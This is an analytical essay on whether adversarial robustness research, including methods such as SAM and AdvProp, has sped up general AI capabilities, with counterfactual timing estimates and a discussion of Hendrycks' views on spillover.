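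*AgentPerturb* (2026) tests newer agents under controlled disturbances and adjusts for their ordinary performance. If an agent scores $S$ normally and $P$ under disturbance, its degradation is

$$100\cdot\frac{S-P}{S} .$$

Degradation is measured relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80 to 72 and a fall from 40 to 36 both count as 10%. Across ten models, the more capable ones tended to degrade less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The three with the highest capability scores, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, degraded on average less than half as much as the other seven. However, a model's robustness on one of the study's two benchmarks was a poor predictor of its robustness on the other.

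Resistance to harmful requests seems to depend more on developers' choices than on general capability. Wang and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks differed greatly between developers' models, even after adjusting for capability. In the comparisons in *Olmo 3*, six reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion weights scored between 94.4 and 95.2 on a mathematics benchmark, but their safety scores ranged from 30.3 to 82.9.

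## Whether the gains would have come without robustness research

Comparing NFNet-F5 with and without SAM shows what SAM added to that network, but not whether the gain depended on robustness research, since people who never studied attacks might have found the same method. SAM and AdvProp are the best cases for examining this question because their papers contain a good deal of evidence about where each method came from and what competed with it.

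### Counterfactual attribution

Let $C(t)$ be the capability of the best models at time $t$, and $C_0(t)$ what it would have been without robustness research. The capability that the research added, minus what the field would have gained anyway, is

$$G(t)=C(t)-C_0(t),$$

and the time it brought forward is the delay $\tau$ for which $C_0(t+\tau)=C(t)$.

Suppose a robustness technique raises the best accuracy on some test from 80% to 82% in January. Without it, other researchers would have reached 81% in July and 82% the following January. If accuracy with the technique stays at 82%, the gain from it is two points at first, one point in July and zero after a year. The technique let researchers reach 82% a year earlier. The gain lasts longer if the other methods can be combined with the technique instead of replacing it.

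The answer also depends on how much of the research we imagine had never been done. Removing a single paper would usually change little, because several groups tend to work on the same problem. Removing everything that followed the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 might change a lot, but nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened instead. Someone judging the whole field needs to estimate that larger effect, while a safety researcher choosing a project mostly needs to know how much a single paper changes.

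Stated motives, citations, authors and funding all give some evidence of where a method came from, but none is conclusive. Researchers write their introductions after the work is done, so the motives they state may not be the ones they started with. They can also absorb an idea without remembering a paper to cite.

### Three methods that perturb the weights

Three groups published methods for training a network at the worst nearby setting of its weights in 2020.

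| Method | First posted | Main aim | Worst-case changes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | April 2020 | Robust accuracy | Weights and images |
| SAM | October 2020 | Ordinary accuracy | Weights |
| Adversarial model perturbation | October 2020 | Ordinary accuracy | Weights |

The earliest came from robustness research. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, wanted adversarially trained networks to resist attacks on new images as well as they resist attacks on training images. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, one network had a robust accuracy of 84% on its training images but only 43% on test images. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap in clean accuracy is below ten points. They therefore added a worst-case change to the weights, $\Delta$, to the usual worst-case change to each image:

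$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{V}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+\Delta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$ limits the change in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Without the inner maximum over images, the objective is almost the same as SAM's, which limits the total change across all the weights.

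A reader could therefore have turned adversarial weight perturbation into SAM by deleting one term, but the results gave little reason to try. Wu and colleagues added their method to five kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.5 to 3.1 points, while changes in clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.7.

Part of the idea came from research on ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues knew that flat minima were associated with good generalization in ordinary training, and asked whether the same held for adversarial training. Their theoretical argument adapts a 2017 result by Behnam Neyshabur and others, and Neyshabur was later one of the four inventors of SAM.

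Foret and colleagues present SAM as a product of work on flat minima, which they trace to a 1995 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They also cite a comparison of 40 possible predictors of generalization, in which a measure based on sharpness did best. They cite neither adversarial weight perturbation nor the papers that introduced the fast gradient sign method and PGD training.

There are some links to robustness all the same. Foret and colleagues describe a June 2020 study of random and adversarial damage to a network's weights as perhaps the closest to their own work, though they call it concurrent, which suggests that they did not build on it. Their formula for the perturbation also has a familiar special case. If the limit applies to the largest change in any one weight, instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change, the formula becomes

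$$\hat\Delta=\rho\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\big),$$

which is the fast gradient sign method applied to weights. They could easily have derived this without reading about attacks, because it follows from a linear approximation and what they call a classical dual norm problem.

The acknowledgements show some contact between researchers in the two fields. Foret and colleagues thank Samy Bengio for feedback, and Bengio had worked with Kurakin and Goodfellow on adversarial training for ImageNet. They also thank Sven Gowal, who coauthored a 2019 paper on adversarial robustness, though his help was with reproducing an EfficientNet. Ideas can spread through conversation without being cited, so the reference list alone can't rule out an influence.

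### Independent discovery of the same method

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, also started from the idea of flat minima and arrived at the same worst-case objective as SAM. They describe SAM as a similar method that was discovered independently. The two methods differ slightly in how they perturb the weights. SAM always moves them the full distance $\rho$, whereas adversarial model perturbation takes a step proportional to the gradient and shortens it only if it exceeds the limit, so it perturbs the weights less where the loss is already flat.

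Zheng and colleagues borrowed the word "adversarial" for their method's name, and they cite adversarial weight perturbation and the use of adversarial training as a regularizer. But these citations come from the version accepted for a 2021 conference, so they do not show what the group had read when it devised the method.

Their experiments also compare perturbed weights directly with perturbed images. These are the test errors of a network called VGG16, averaged over ten runs:

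| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.14% | 6.32% | 27.84% |
| Adversarial changes to images | 2.94% | 6.49% | 29.12% |
| Random changes to weights | 3.19% | 6.30% | 27.81% |
| Adversarial changes to weights | 2.73% | 5.65% | 25.60% |
| Mixup | 3.09% | 5.48% | 26.81% |

Training on adversarial images lowered the error on one dataset and raised it on the other two, while adversarially perturbing the weights lowered it on all three. The image results alone would have given little reason to expect this. But perturbing the weights made training take about 1.8 times as long, and mixup did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

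Removing the SAM paper from history would probably have made almost no difference to when the method appeared, since another group posted nearly the same one in the same month. (It might have spread more slowly, because Zheng and colleagues did not test theirs on ImageNet in their main experiments.)

Without any robustness research, SAM might have come somewhat later, but the surviving evidence is too thin to estimate how much later. People had wanted flat minima since 1995, and Foret and colleagues say that efficient and effective algorithms for finding them had been elusive. Their 2020 solution, SAM, takes one gradient step towards a higher loss before each update. Adversarial training had used the same kind of step on images since 2014, and that example may have made the idea easier to think of. But researchers also had a stronger reason to look for better regularizers, because networks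 that could memorize their training data were growing rapidly.

### Whether AdvProp was robustness research

Xie and colleagues say they developed AdvProp to improve accuracy using adversarial examples, not to defend against them, so judged by its aim it is capabilities research.

AdvProp depends much more on robustness research than SAM, which can be explained without mentioning attacks. AdvProp requires adversarial examples, which it generates with the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues, and its mixture of clean and adversarial images comes from Goodfellow and Kurakin. Robustness researchers also found the problem AdvProp was designed to solve, the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

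Others had already reused attacks in this way. Virtual adversarial training did so in 2015, and *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) observed that most adversarial training was aimed at robustness and proposed a version aimed at test accuracy. This version perturbs the signals between a network's layers, using gradients from images of a different class. In each case, the people looking for accuracy took their tools from published work on attacks. Even if a safety researcher cares only about robustness, others can reuse a published attack to improve accuracy.

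The two fields also share some authors and funders. Jonathon Shlens helped invent both the fast gradient sign method and RandAugment, a purely random augmentation that competed with AdvProp. The National Natural Science Foundation of China supported both adversarial weight perturbation, which was for robustness, and adversarial model perturbation, which was for accuracy. AdvProp came from an internship at Google, with partial support from the US Office of Naval Research. None of these papers lists a funder devoted to reducing risks from AI.

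### How soon other methods matched AdvProp

The time that AdvProp brought forward is easier to estimate than SAM's, because many groups were competing on the same ImageNet test.

1. **Set the target.** AdvProp appeared in November 2019 and reached 85.5% with EfficientNet-B8 without outside data. With the smaller B7, it reached 85.2%.
2. **Check what was already available.** In September 2019, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, had reached 85.0% with B7, which was not quite enough.
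3. **Find the next method that reached the target without adversarial examples.** In March 2020, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation*, reached 85.5% with B7. With B8 they reached 85.7% according to their text, or 85.8% according to their results table.
4. **Leave out results that depend on worst-case training.** *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) reached 85.7% with B8 in the same month, but did so by fine-tuning a network already trained with AdvProp. MaxUp's 85.8% does not count either, because it trains on the worst of several altered images.
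5. **Subtract the dates.** November 2019 to March 2020 is about four months.

Strong augmentation can distort a picture so much that its original label no longer fits, a problem unrelated to attacks. The March 2020 method addresses this by also training the network to match the probabilities that a second, already trained network assigns to the distorted picture, a technique called knowledge distillation.

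The true figure could be lower than four months. Wei, Xiao and colleagues also list an ordinary EfficientNet-L2, with more than five times as many weights as B8, at 85.5% without outside data, but they don't date the result. If it came before AdvProp, AdvProp did not bring the score forward, although it reached that score with a much smaller network.

It could also be higher, because the competing work was not fully independent. Wei, Xiao and colleagues took the design of B8 from the AdvProp paper, and may have worked faster because AdvProp had given them a record to beat. Their B7 result did not depend on the B8 design, but they may still have reached it faster because of that record. The estimate also covers only clean accuracy. AdvProp improved accuracy on corrupted and unusual photographs as well, and a method that matches its clean accuracy may not match those gains.

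When AdvProp appeared, its advantage was already small. On B7, it scored 0.7 points higher than AutoAugment, the baseline in its own paper, but only 0.2 points higher than RandAugment. A public copy of the RandAugment network was less accurate, at 84.7% according to Foret and colleagues, which would make the difference 0.5 points. Compared with basic preprocessing, RandAugment added 1.0 point and AdvProp on its own added 0.9. On B8, RandAugment reached 85.4%, only 0.1 points below AdvProp, or about 50 of the 50,000 validation images.

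### Judgements by Hendrycks and coauthors

In a series of posts on what they call pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) rated research areas partly by how much progress in each would improve general capabilities, a spillover they want to avoid. They wrote that spillover is easy to avoid in vision, because nearly all adversarial robustness methods fail to improve clean accuracy, and adversarial training "dramatically reduces" it. In text, they thought that automated attacks do not improve general capabilities much, but that adversarial examples written by people seem to.

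Their view of vision is right about methods built for defence. AdvProp and SAM are exceptions only if they count as robustness research, and "nearly all" allows a few exceptions anyway.

The controlled experiments on text give more support to the opposite view. ALUM, which uses an automated attack, beat ordinary pretraining of about the same length. In the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues, questions that people wrote to fool a model helped less on most other datasets than ordinary questions did. Hendrycks and Woodside may have been comparing human-written adversarial examples with no new data. New examples written by people contain facts and reasoning that perturbed embeddings cannot supply, so they could well improve a model. But ordinary examples would provide most of the same benefit, so the improvement would be weak evidence of spillover from robustness research.

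Hendrycks has also said that if adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would move into the area in large numbers, and safety researchers should then work on something else. This standard classifies a research area by its results rather than by its name or its founders' intentions.

Once hundreds of capabilities researchers work on a technique, one more safety researcher would do little harm, because they would hardly speed it up. They would also do little good, because others would soon make the same discoveries. The reason for leaving would therefore have less to do with danger than it first appears. The risk of spillover is greatest earlier, when a safety researcher might be the first to notice that a defence also improves accuracy.

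### Robustness that makes products more useful

All of these assessments measure spillover by general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy, which critics argue is too narrow. A company may be unable to sell an AI agent that strangers can hijack with a hidden instruction. If robustness research solves that problem, the company can sell the agent and spend the revenue on larger models. On this view, any robustness work that succeeds in practice speeds up AI development, even if it never improves benchmark scores.

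Hendrycks accepts that safety has commercial value and that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe. But he considers the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and says that a rule against everything that might speed up AI would exclude too much. Even talking about the dangers of AI could attract investors, and he does not regard that as a reason to keep quiet. He also prefers to track general capabilities because researchers can measure them and they are a dominant factor in AI development.

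Neither side estimates how much robustness adds to revenue or investment, and an effect that is easy to measure may still be small. The size probably varies a lot. Slightly better resistance to altered pixels would add few sales, but reliable protection against hijacking could open entire markets for AI agents.

The risk framework of Hendrycks and Mazeika helps clarify the disagreement. They treat risk as an interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and say that robustness reduces vulnerability. But exposure rises if a more robust product also reaches many more people. If the three factors were literally multiplied, which Hendrycks and Mazeika do not intend, halving vulnerability while tripling exposure would raise the risk by half.

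Researchers studying flat minima or augmentation could have reached the same accuracy as SAM or AdvProp, but only some form of robustness work can make an agent hard to hijack. Companies have strong reasons to pay for that work, though, so an individual safety researcher may still speed it up only slightly.

### Studies of algorithmic progress

Economists and AI researchers have estimated how much AI progress comes from better methods and how much from more computation. They usually treat better methods as whatever is left over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the conventional model as

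$$C=A\cdot T,$$

where $C$ is an index of capability, $T$ is training computation and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. If capability rises a thousandfold while computation rises a hundredfold, $A$ must have risen tenfold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), based on hundreds of language models, that better algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years. The computation used for training rose by a factor of ten million over the same period.

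A 10,000-fold improvement spread evenly over ten years is about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 1.4-fold every four months. A technique that brought all of language modelling forward by four months would therefore help about as much as 40% more computation. AdvProp did far less, since it brought forward only one score on one image benchmark and used several times the usual computation.

Gundlach and colleagues find that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements whose benefit depends on scale, so the estimated rate of progress varies with the older algorithm chosen for comparison. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which, past some point, better algorithms add nothing without more computation. Scale dependence matters for attribution because a robustness technique tested on a small network could help much more or much less in a leading model. For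 example, AdvProp's gains grew with network size, while several other techniques helped less after pretraining on more data.

These studies cannot show how much robustness research contributed, because the leftover term combines every improvement other than extra computation, whatever its origin. Gundlach and colleagues divide this term into architectures, optimization and other training practices, so SAM would count as optimization whether it came from work on flat minima or on defending against attackers.

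Their evidence also comes from pretraining, so they would miss benefits that appear only after fine-tuning, such as SAM's reduction in forgetting.
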